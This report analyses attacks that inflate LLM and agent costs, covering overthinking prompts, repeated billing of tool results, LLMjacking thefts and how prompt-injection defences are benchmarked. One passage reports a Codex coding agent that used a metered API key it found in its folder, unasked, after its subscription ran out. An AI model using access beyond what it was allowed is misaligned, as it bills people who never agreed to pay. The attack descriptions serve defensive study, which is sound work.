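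ThinkTrap inputs made for one model transferred poorly to unrelated models, where most replies were under 800 tokens. They transferred better between models trained on the same DeepSeek data. ThinkTrap did not measure the quality of the answers, so it offers no evidence that such replies would look normal to a user.

An attacker who sends these requests with their own API key pays for the output. The attack becomes a denial of wallet only if the requests go through an operator's service, such as the shop's support chat, or through another account the victim pays for. In an operator's service, the system prompt and retrieved documents would surround the attacker's text, and the ThinkTrap experiments did not test whether the attack would still work.

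*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reports replies up to 31.5 times longer than normal when the attacker has full access to the model's internals. Nobody outside the provider has that access to a closed commercial model. For an attacker who can only send queries, the maximum was 18.5 times.

### Cost, delay and load are different harms

High token counts, slow service and overloaded machines are harms that affect different people, though papers on long output often treat the first as implying the other two.

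| What increases | How researchers measure it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens billed | Input and output tokens, multiplied by their prices | Whoever pays for the call, usually the operator |
| Delay for other users | Waiting time before the first token, and time per token after that | Other people using the same servers |
| Load on the machines | Share of computing time, and memory in use | The provider, or an operator that runs its own model |

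In the running example, the long calls' share of the bill differs from their share of the model's work. Suppose one call in ten runs to 8,000 output tokens and the rest stay at 500. The long calls then account for 51% of the bill but 64% of the output tokens, and therefore 64% of the passes through the model. Liu and colleagues found a similar share of load when they simulated a server that handled one request at a time and limited replies to about 32,000 tokens. Hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed 4.3 legitimate requests per minute instead of 8.5.

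The halving depends heavily on the simulated queue. Commercial-scale systems usually process many requests together and can admit a new one as soon as any other finishes, a method called continuous batching. A long request then occupies one place in the batch while short requests pass through the others. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured this on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Even when 50–75% of the requests were hostile and had very long outputs, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. The hostile requests still generated all their tokens, so whoever was paying for them would have been billed in full.

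This protection works only while the server has spare memory, because the stored results of a long request take up space until it finishes. In a heavier test in the same paper, the same kind of long request raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds. Memory was also the bottleneck in ThinkTrap's load tests, which Li and colleagues ran on their own machines, not on a commercial service. Throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, and the service sometimes failed completely. One of those setups used four older consumer graphics cards and a general-purpose software library, so the result is more relevant to a small operator running its own model than to a customer of a large provider.

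Who pays also depends on the contract. An operator billed by the token pays for long replies, and the provider earns money from them. Under a flat monthly subscription, the user pays the same however much the model generates, and the company selling the subscription absorbs the extra cost. Liu and colleagues therefore treat providers with subscription plans as the main victims of their attack.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study attacks by a dishonest provider, which secretly makes its model write more and charges the customer for the extra output. On four open models, each of their five methods increased the average output more than tenfold, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. They also tested 15 commercial services and found behaviour consistent with such inflation in seven. This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't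 prove fraud, because their definition of inflation covers any undisclosed change that lengthens output, including one meant to improve answers.

### Why content filters can miss a costly request

A filter that checks for harmful meaning or hostile instructions can miss a request whose only problem is the amount of computation it takes, just as it can miss the overlong tool results described earlier. The request may be harmless in content and receive a correct answer. Kumar and colleagues ran the OverThink attack against three products meant to detect unsafe or injected text (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), and none flagged it.

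Filters built to detect wasteful requests have done better, but only against some attacks. The resource-consumption survey by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes overthinking, in which the model stays on task and eventually stops, from "unbounded drift", in which it loses track of the task or falls into a loop. Software can often recognise a loop by its repetition, but overthinking is harder to catch because it looks like a thorough answer.

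Liu and colleagues tested two checks for detecting these attacks with Qwen3-32B. One looked for unnatural text in the request, and the other used a second model to judge whether the request or the start of the reply seemed designed to waste computation. Together the checks caught every request from two earlier attacks, but only 1.6% of the requests from ReasoningBomb, which read like ordinary questions. They also flagged 1.1% of the genuine competition problems, so they barely distinguished ReasoningBomb requests from honest ones.

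Output length alone doesn't cleanly separate attacks from legitimate requests either. The attack requests in that test produced an average of 19,698 output tokens, compared with 12,662 for the competition problems and 1,394 for simple factual questions. A shop whose customers ask only about parcels could treat any 10,000-token reply as a fault, but a mathematics tutoring service could not, because some of its most expensive requests would come from students with hard homework.

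## How tool results are billed again on every turn

An agent makes many model calls in a session, and each one usually includes everything that came before it. The operator therefore pays for an early tool result again, as input, on every later call.

OpenAI bills all earlier tokens in a conversation as input, even when it stores the conversation for the operator. Under Anthropic's *Pricing*, web search results also count as input in later steps of the same turn and in later turns.

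Resending the history is normal and often necessary. An agent that compares two deliveries needs the first lookup's result when it reads the second. Dropping old results saves money but may remove facts the agent needs later.

An attacker who controls a connected tool can exploit this repeated billing without breaking anything. The operator approved the tool once, and that approval doesn't limit how often the operator pays for the tool's results. Zhang and colleagues reported the risk to several software projects, including the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tools to models. The toolkit's maintainers had closed the report by the time the researchers published. They replied that limiting how results go back to the model is the job of the application running the agent.

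### Adding up a session

Suppose a session starts with an input of P tokens, and each call leads to a tool result of T tokens on average. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. Over N calls, the cumulative input is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The first term covers the starting prompt, which the model processes N times. The second term covers the tool results. The first result appears in N − 1 later calls, the next in N − 2, and so on down to the last, which appears in one.

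With P = 1,000 and T = 2,000, ten calls process 10,000 + 45 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 19,000 different tokens by the end. Twenty calls process 20,000 + 190 × 2,000 = 400,000. Doubling the number of calls quadruples the input, and at the illustrative price of $3 per million tokens the cost rises from $0.30 to $1.20. T should also include the model's own tool calls and comments, which the formula leaves out even though they stay in the history.

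The context window does little to stop this, because it limits the size of each call, not the session total. The twentieth call contains 39,000 tokens, less than 4% of a one-million-token window. At this rate of growth, a session would fill the window only after 500 calls. By then it would have processed 250 million tokens, at a cost of $750 without caching.

Input costs can also grow large without an attacker. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. If an agent opens such a paper after the first of ten calls, it adds 1.125 million tokens to the session's input, or about $3.38 before any discount.

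Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small experiment. An agent using GPT-5.5 retrieved a three-page document, one page at a time, through a tool whose name and description never changed. In one session, they added 400 tokens of padding to the first result only, and each of the three later calls was 404 to 407 tokens longer than in a session without padding. In another session, they padded every result, and the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task correctly in all eight sessions, but the researchers discarded the token counts from two of them because of unexplained jumps.

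### What caching changes

Discounts for cached input make this repetition cheaper. On most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read text from the cache, and 1.25 times the normal price to store text there for five minutes. The table applies those rates to the same example, assuming every repeated token comes from the cache, and excludes output costs.

| Calls | Cumulative input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
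|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| 20 | 400,000 | $1.20 | $0.25 |
| 40 | 1,600,000 | $4.80 | $0.75 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | $30.00 | $3.69 |

Caching saves about two thirds of the cost at ten calls and almost nine tenths at a hundred. It does not change the number of tokens, so the repeated tokens still grow with the square of the number of calls. This growth is hard to see in short sessions, because most of the cost comes from storing new text. Doubling the calls from 10 to 20 multiplies the discounted cost by 2.7, while doubling them from 100 to 200 would multiply it by 3.6.

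In this example, spending on cached text overtakes spending on new text at the 27th call, when the input reaches 53,000 tokens. *Expensively quadratic*, a post on exe.dev's company blog, gives a similar estimate for coding agents, with cached reads dominating costs by about 50,000 tokens. A steeper discount on cached text delays the crossover. It would come at the 102nd call if cached text were billed at a fortieth of the normal price, the rate Anthropic charges on Claude Fable 5.1.

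In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) observed the effect in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. They added a malicious skill, a package of instructions and code that extends what the agent can do. At the strongest setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed about 310,000 input tokens, 95% of them from the cache, compared with 61,000 for an ordinary request. Dong and Lu put the costs at $1.01 and $0.19 respectively, but they left out the cache discount and describe their costs as upper bounds. With the discount, the attacked request would cost a little over 20 cents and the ordinary one about 5 cents, still a difference of more than four times.

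### Larger history, longer output, more turns

A tool's results can raise the cost of a session by adding text to the history, leading the model to write more, or leading it to make more calls, which researchers usually count as turns.

In the ten-call example, doubling the size of each result raises the total input from 100,000 tokens to 190,000. Doubling the number of calls raises it to 400,000, because every extra call processes the whole history again.

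Longer output costs the operator twice. If the model writes 1,000 extra tokens in each of the ten calls, the output costs 15 cents at the illustrative price of $15 per million. If those tokens stay in the history, later calls process them as input for another 13.5 cents. The total of 28.5 cents is nearly as much as the session's original input cost of 30 cents.

The attacker directly controls the size of the tool results but can only influence how much the model writes and whether it calls the tool again. A model that stops after two calls limits the damage, whatever the tool returns.

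### Measurements in six model families

Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) measured these effects in 243 sessions with models from six families. They summarise each session with an amplification factor, which divides the input of all its calls by the input of the first:

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

Here p₁ is the number of input tokens in the first call, and p_N is the number in the last. The ten-call example has an amplification factor of 100,000 / 1,000 = 100, and the twenty-call example has a factor of 400. A legitimate session that uses tools also has a factor above one, because it resends its history.

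The highest factor in the study was 14,293. The table covers the simplest attack, which returned large tool results from the start. Each figure is based on 5 to 11 sessions.

| Model family | Honest sessions, median | Attacked sessions, median | Attacked sessions, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 3,600 | 3,602 |
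| Qwen-3-235B | 1.0 | 834 | 1,461 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 107 | 193 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |

The same attack multiplied GPT-4o's typical factor by 162 and had no visible effect on Llama's. All nine attacked Llama sessions ended within two turns, so the history had almost no time to build up. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the factor rose with the average number of turns (rank correlation 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). Cutting recorded attacks short after two to four turns shrank the gap between the more and less affected families from about fourfold to about 1.5-fold. The formula predicts this narrowing because the number of calls is the only squared quantity in it.

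Qwen's honest sessions have a factor of exactly 1.0, which means the model made a single call. Its honest and attacked sessions therefore differ in whether the agent took several turns, and they also differ in the task and in what the tool returned.

### Why 14,293 times can mean a few dollars

The study's dollar figures come from a slightly larger set of 256 sessions, of which the researchers could price 78 by applying list prices to the recorded tokens. The most expensive of the 69 attacked sessions cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of the nine honest ones. Of the attacked sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, the level at which one of the study's controls would cut a session off. Attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average, and honest ones cost $0.014. At those averages, an operator handling a thousand sessions a day would pay $820 a day if every session used the attacker's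 tool and $14 if none did.

The worst attacked session cost about 136 times as much as the worst honest one. That is a serious increase, but it is only about a hundredth of the reported amplification factor of 14,293. The amplification factor compares a session with its own first call, and honest sessions also score well above one, with a maximum of 209. Dividing the median for attacked sessions by the median for honest ones gives 162 for GPT-4o and 183 for Mistral-Large, which is much closer to the price ratio.

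The amplification factor also depends heavily on the length of the first call. If the ten-call example started with 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the cumulative input would rise from 100,000 to 190,000 tokens and the cost from $0.30 to $0.57, but the factor would fall from 100 to 19. A service with a long system prompt and many tool definitions can therefore look safer by this measure while paying more.

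For the same reason, an operator cannot get a useful estimate by multiplying the input tokens in their own first call by 14,293. The text that a tool adds doesn't grow in proportion to the operator's prompt. For the parcel question, whose first call had 1,750 input tokens, the multiplication would give 25 million tokens and a bill of $75. An operator can get a better estimate by putting the size of their prompt, the largest tool result they accept and the highest number of turns they allow into the cumulative formula.

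In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and honest sessions on two providers, all of which completed the same task in exactly four turns. After cache discounts, the attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the honest ones. The attack had little opportunity to add cost because the sessions were short and the agent could finish the task.

The study shows clearly that the effect exists, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect usually is. Some cells contain only five sessions, and results varied widely between repetitions of the same attack. The main models, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be quicker or slower to give up on an unhelpful tool. The tool ran inside the test program instead of on a remote server, so the experiment left out the delays and size limits of a real connection.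 The records also omit the maximum number of turns per session, so it is unclear how many of the long sessions ended because the model stopped and how many because the test program cut them off. This matters a great deal when cost grows with the square of the number of turns.

### Other measurements, and why nobody can rank them

Other researchers have studied agents that consume too much, each with a different attacker and a different measure.

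Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, assumed an attacker who can add new tools to an agent's existing set. They tested Qwen-Code, a coding agent, with its normal 44 tools and then with 14 malicious ones added. The added tools led the agent into loops in which each call looked reasonable on its own. Over seven programming problems, the increase in total input and output tokens ranged from 5.5 times with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142.4 times with MiniMax-M2. Sessions could run for up to 1,000 turns, and some used up their computing budget without producing an answer.

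The increase was smaller in a simpler general-purpose agent, at up to 14.6 times. On difficult science questions, most models in that agent stayed close to their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. But on a set of short programming tasks, three of the models fell below 10% accuracy. An operator would probably learn of such a drop in accuracy from complaints, but when accuracy holds, the bill might be the only sign of the extra token use.

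Dong and Lu wanted to test in a real installation what earlier researchers had tried only in simulation. In one simulation, a malicious tool drew six models into long chains of calls on two standard sets of tool-use tasks. The attack raised the cost per query by up to 658 times and was designed to keep the final answer correct. In OpenClaw, Dong and Lu's own attack multiplied cumulative input by 2.74 to 16.40 across three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase, from about 13,000 tokens to 219,000, and its cost rose from $0.019 to $0.286. It returned the expected answer each time and never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total, so almost all of the extra cost came from processing the history again.

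| Study | Setting | What the figure compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Test program, six model families | All of a session's input with its first call | Up to 14,293 times |
| The earlier simulation | Two sets of tool-use tasks, six models | Cost of a query with and without the attack | Up to 658 times |
| Lee and colleagues | Coding agent, five models, seven problems | All tokens with and without the added tools | 5.5 to 142.4 times |
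| Dong and Lu | OpenClaw installation, three models | Cumulative input with that of an ordinary request | 2.74 to 16.40 times |

The multiples in the last column have different denominators, so they don't show that the attack in Zhang and colleagues' study is the most dangerous or that the one on OpenClaw is the mildest. Zhang and colleagues divide by a single call, which can be very short. An ordinary request to OpenClaw already involves between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, partly because the agent includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every call, whether or not it uses them. With a baseline that large, the same number of added tokens produces a smaller multiple.

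Even within a single study, a higher multiple does not always mean a higher total cost or token count. In OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a multiple of only 5.12, less than a third of Gemini's, but the attacked request cost $1.01, compared with $0.29 for Gemini. Claude also failed to return the expected answer, so the user would have paid the most without getting it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M2 had the highest multiple but used 6.5 million tokens per problem, while GLM-4.6, with a multiple of 101.3, used 33.8 million.

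Ranking the studies by cost instead of by multiple changes their order. At the illustrative input price of $3 per million tokens, GLM-4.6's 33.8 million tokens would cost about $100 before any cache discount. That is about thirty times the price of the most expensive session in Zhang and colleagues' study, although the multiple is less than a hundredth as large. Cost isn't a fair way to rank the attacks either, because the attackers had different powers, from changing the results of an approved tool to installing new tools or skills, and the sessions had different tasks and limits.

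### When the history fills the operator's server

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines attacks on memory and disk space instead of tokens. The attacker is an ordinary remote user who sends prompts through an agent's web interface. Using an automated testing tool called AgentDoS, the researchers found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of these have since received entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. They tested whether each agent stopped responding, so they give no cost multiple. Each agent ran on the minimum hardware it required, or on 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if its developers had specified no minimum, so a larger server would take longer to fail.

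The flaws arise for a similar reason to the token costs. Developers cannot predict which intermediate results an agent will need later, so they tend to keep most of them. Some agents released data at the end of an exchange, some at the end of the session and some never. In five well-known applications, 38% of the stored items that agents never released came from tools such as those that download files for the model to analyse.

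One of the agents kept every tool result in memory until the session ended but, by default, did not send the history back to the model. This saved its operator from paying for the same tokens again, but it also meant the conversation could never reach the model's context limit, which would otherwise have stopped it. The stored history could therefore grow until the server ran out of memory.

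## Bills run up through stolen keys, open endpoints and automated traffic

The largest bills on public record usually came from someone who got hold of a key or a cloud login and used it to send a huge number of requests at the owner's expense. Oversized tool results and drawn-out reasoning did not cause these bills.

A thief with a valid key can go straight to the provider, whereas someone who manipulates a prompt is limited to what the operator's service can do. Google's investigators place these at opposite ends of a range, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). At the low end, people get a company's support chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code, and at the high end, criminals bypass the chatbot and use the model directly.

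### The METR theft of March 2026

One attacker combined the two methods against METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published an account of the attack in August (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, and had deliberately put the agents' control page on the public internet behind a Google login. But the software, which the researcher had built with heavy use of AI, had a flaw that made the login check fail open, meaning that the page let everyone in when the check stopped working. The software gave no warning, and for several days anyone who found the page could give the agents orders.

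METR suspects that the attacker was looking for hastily built AI sites that might hold keys. The attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it, then added their own login credential so they could return to the server. Over three weeks they used the key to run publicly available models, consuming credits that would have been worth about $600,000.

The request for the key was a direct prompt injection, but a weak example. The broken login had let the attacker act as the researcher, and METR mentions no elaborate wording. Anyone who can log in to a server can often read a key stored there without asking an agent, so a refusal might only have delayed the theft. The request did not make any call more expensive, and the cost came later, from using the key.

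METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its staff regularly run evaluations that use very large numbers of tokens. They were also used to seeing strange errors, including warnings about exceeded rate limits, many of which did not reflect high usage.
- Its internal usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit a rate limit.
- It was not paying for the tokens. The model's developer had granted the credits for free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time METR had no way to set a limit on a key of this kind.

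Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the $600,000 as the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss, because the credits were free. The unnamed developer supplied the computing, and neither account gives its cost. The free credits probably also helped the thief, since an unexpected invoice is one of the most common ways victims discover a stolen key.

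Staff eventually realised that no evaluation explained the rise in usage and traced it to the researcher's server. They shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company. METR and Calif, its security consultancy, found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one key.

METR then tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on machines it does not own, and now requires a security review before a researcher publishes an application. It expanded its monitoring, cut down on false alarms, made its credentials expire sooner and added spending alerts to keys where it could. In March, METR's staff had learned to disregard odd signals, so cutting false alarms may matter as much as adding new alerts.

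### LLMjacking and the resale market

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen model access at the owner's expense. The name comes from cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Sysdig dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. In one early case, its researchers saw 80,000 calls in three hours, which cost the victim between $24,000 and $30,000, MSSP Alert reports. The researchers pointed out that mining can be detected by a rise in processor use, while a thief's call to a model looks much like any other user's.

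Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on several incidents that its security business Mandiant handled during the year. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Summarising across incidents, the report gives charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a single incident in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one organisation with nearly $1 million in token costs. That organisation may also be one of those behind the $1 million total, so adding the two figures could count the same loss twice. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists a loss of nearly $1 million at an unnamed organisation,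 which could well be the same case.

Those calls cost a little under $2 each on average, well over a hundred times as much as the 2,500-token example call and at least five times as much as the calls in Sysdig's early case. The news accounts give no token counts. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a call with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $2, and a long agent session can easily contain calls of that size. The people using the stolen access may have been running agents, and such heavy use would be enough to explain the bill.

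The attacker was supplying a service called Jet Night, which sells unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. Markovic puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The service has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly plans to take in what this victim lost in a working day.

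Jet Night is what Google calls an "LLM Mixer", a service that pools stolen access from many victims and resells it. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, describes how some criminals break in and others run the resale. In another of Google's cases, an attacker used a web address that imitated one of a company's own to route the company's access to a reseller called newapi.pro, whose paying customers used up the company's quotas. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on.

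Attackers most often got in with stolen cloud credentials. These are more powerful than a single model key because they may let the thief create new keys or turn on new services. *LLMjacking*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), describes several incidents in which the victim had never used the AI service. The attackers switched on Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API and ran up the bill in "minutes or hours". A company can therefore receive a large model bill even if it runs no LLM-backed API and nobody on its staff is watching for such a bill.

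### Endpoints that anyone can use

A thief needs no key if a server runs a model for anyone who sends it a request. METR's researcher had such a server for several days without knowing it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security set up decoy servers that looked like exposed AI systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

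Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* connects this activity to a marketplace, silver.inc, that resold access at discounts of 40% to 60% while the owners paid full price. The marketplace tried to check endpoints, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so adding a login a week later may be too late.

The decoys measured attempts, so the 35,000 sessions are weak evidence of how many real operators lost money or how much they lost. The loss is a large invoice if the endpoint passes requests on to a commercial provider, but more likely a slow service if the operator runs the model on their own hardware.

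### A $180 account with an $82,314 bill

A team of three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. Between 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used the team's Google Cloud key to run Gemini's text and image models, running up $82,314.44 in charges. The developers feared that even a third of that sum could bankrupt them. Maruccia's source for the story, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, is a Reddit post by one of the developers.

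A Google representative answered that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials under the company's Shared Responsibility Model. When Maruccia wrote, Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Some commenters claimed that the team had published the key in a code repository, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it.

The developers argued that a provider should stop, or ask for confirmation, when spending jumps this far. The bill was more than 450 times the usual monthly amount, and daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, from about $6 to about $41,000. Even a very crude check would have caught a jump that large. An automatic stop would also take a product offline when it suddenly became popular, but asking the customer first would avoid much of that harm. Okta reports that some providers now detect this kind of abuse, log the affected users out and remove their stored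 payment cards.

One of the simplest ways to lose a key is to put it in code that an app sends to every visitor's browser. This happened in a smaller case described in *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's developer forum by a physician who was not a professional developer. The physician built a medical app with Antigravity, a Google coding agent, and had told the agent to flag unsafe practices. The agent still put a Gemini key in the browser code, and someone collected it and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

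### A search crawler and a coding agent

In August 2026 the programmer Steven Yue found a charge of about $600 from Google on a credit card statement. Yue at first wondered whether someone had stolen a key, but the charge came from a demonstration site that imitated a discussion forum for programmers (Yue, 2026, *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*). The site stored no pages, so each time a visitor opened one, the server called Gemini to generate fictional posts, users and comments.

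According to the server's logs, all the traffic came from a single address belonging to Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search engine. A crawler opens a page and follows its links, usually until it finds no new ones. Every visit to Yue's site produced a new page with new links, so the crawler never finished, and each page it opened cost Yue money. Spending averaged about $20 a day in July. Google was charging Yue to generate pages for its own crawler, and many of the invented articles ended up in its search results.

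Googlebot was behaving as designed, and its requests contained no instructions to the model. The problem was that any visitor, human or bot, could trigger paid model calls without limit. This case is the closest here to the original serverless form of denial of wallet, except that nobody intended harm. Yue left the site running and added a spending cap.

The second accident happened on a developer's own computer in July 2026. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer describes running OpenAI's coding agent Codex under a subscription, in a folder that also held an application's API key. When Codex used up the subscription allowance, it wrote a program to continue the work through the metered API, which cost $453 in one day. The developer accepts part of the blame for trusting Codex with a setup that had proved safe only with a different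 agent. As at METR, the agent could read a key that somebody else would have to pay for, but here it used the key without any request from an attacker.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Way in | Duration | Cost | Who paid | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Login failed open, agent disclosed its key | Three weeks | About $600,000 in credits | Nobody was billed; the developer had given the credits for free | A login that fails closed, a limit on the key |
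| Jet Night's supplier | Stolen API keys | Under eight hours | Nearly $1 million | Billed to the victim | A fast automatic cut-off |
| Gemini key | Compromised key, cause disputed | About two days | $82,314 | Billed to the developers | A stop at abnormal spending |
| Medical app | Key in browser code | Not stated | About $6,700 | Charged to the app's developer | Keeping the key on the server |
| Search crawler | Public pages that each called a model | Several weeks | About $600 | The site's owner | A spending cap, limits on automated visitors |
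| Codex session | Key in the agent's folder | One day | $453 | The key's owner | Keeping the key out of the agent's reach |

The speed of the loss varies even more than its size. METR lost credits at about $20 a minute, so an alert acted on within a day would have kept the loss to around $30,000. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim about $2,000 a minute. An alert read the next morning would have come after the calls had finished, so only an automatic control could have limited that bill.

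Better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference in five of the six cases. In the METR case it might have protected the key for a while, but the attacker would still have controlled the agents and could have run up charges through them.

### What the published cases leave out

None of these six cases involved text written to make a model more expensive to run. Only the attacker in the METR case is known to have manipulated a prompt, and did so to get the key.

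That count comes from a biased sample. Victims and journalists publicise large or strange bills, and are less likely to report that a shop pays 30% too much for its support chat. Google's cases come from organisations that called in Mandiant, presumably because the damage was serious. Google, Sysdig, Pillar Security and Okta all sell security products or services, so they have a reason to publicise the threats they can help with. The accounts of the Gemini key and the medical app come from the people who received the bills, and both wanted Google to change its safeguards.

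Uneven detection probably adds to the bias. Half a million unexplained calls are obvious once someone looks, but replies with ten times the normal amount of reasoning look like ordinary traffic. An operator could pay for them for months and attribute the increase to growth. Khodayari and colleagues found attempts to cause very long output on the open web, but no one has traced a published bill to one.

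Theft may also actually be more common, because a thief can sell a stolen key, whereas inflating a shop's bill earns the attacker nothing directly and appeals mainly to someone who wants to hurt the shop. Inflating a bill is also slow. The most expensive attacked session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $3.40, so an attacker would need about 294,000 such sessions to run up a $1 million bill.

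## How defences are tested and what a success rate means

Public incidents are too few and too unevenly reported for an operator to estimate how often injected text would get past a particular defence. Researchers therefore stage attacks and measure the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. This rate depends at least as much on the attacker they simulate as on the model.

### A user task, a planted instruction and two checks

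AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, has 97 user tasks in simulated services, such as an email client, a bank and a travel-booking site. The agent works through tools, and the test plants the attacker's instruction in something a tool returns. For example, a user might ask a banking agent to pay the bill in a file that also contains an instruction to send money to someone else. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 security cases.

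After each run, the test checks whether the attacker got the money and whether the agent paid the bill. The first check alone would give a useless agent that stops work at any unusual sentence an attack success rate of zero. The second alone would miss an agent that pays both the bill and the attacker. Researchers also run the user tasks without an attack to measure how much a defence reduces the agent's ordinary usefulness.

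*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for comparing defences, criticises earlier benchmarks for giving the attacker simplistic goals, such as making the model name the world's longest river. Its own test cases use goals that a real attacker might pursue, including phishing links, product promotion and false claims that a subscription has expired. The paper also describes a situation that is very hard to defend against, in which the attacker wants a wrong answer to the same question the user asked. For example, a tampered tracking result might say that a parcel arrived yesterday. A model that repeats this is relying on false data rather than following a hidden command, so a defence that looks for instructions won't detect the attack.

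The two checks, for a forbidden action and a finished task, don't measure token use. On their own, they would count most of the OverThink runs as successful defences, because the answers stayed correct. An operator worried about the bill also needs to check how many tokens were used.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence. Geng and colleagues class AgentDojo and seven other benchmarks as static. Anyone can add attacks to AgentDojo, but researchers have mostly reported results on its fixed set.

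Narisetty and colleagues describe the attacker that most researchers in this field now assume. It controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep trying, but it cannot alter the model or the code that enforces the rules. Adaptive attackers like this one still differ in what they can see and how much they can spend.

| | Static test | Adaptive, through queries alone | Adaptive, with the model's internals |
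|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the defence | Nothing | How it works | How it works |
| Sees after a failure | Nothing it can use | The reply, or only whether the attack worked | The reply and the model's internal calculations |
| May spend | A fixed number of tries per case | A limited number of queries | Mostly computing time on its own copy |

The last column applies mainly to models that anyone can download, but querying other models is cheap. At $0.0135 per call, as in the earlier example, 200 attempts cost $2.70, so even an attacker with little money could afford as many attempts as a 200-attempt test allows.

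A low attack success rate on a static test shows that a defence stops the attacks in that test. The defence's developers may have seen those attacks while building it, and a real attacker who fails with one can try something else. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break most of twelve published defences, with success rates above 90%.

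Static tests are still useful because they take few resources to run and anyone can repeat them. They can also show that a defence is bad, since one that fails against old attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's November 2025 results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

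If every attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported figures are a little lower at ten and far lower at a hundred.

The most likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Suppose each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%. This hypothetical mixture reproduces the reported figures almost exactly.

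| Attempts | Reported | Every case equally hard | 63% of cases soft, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

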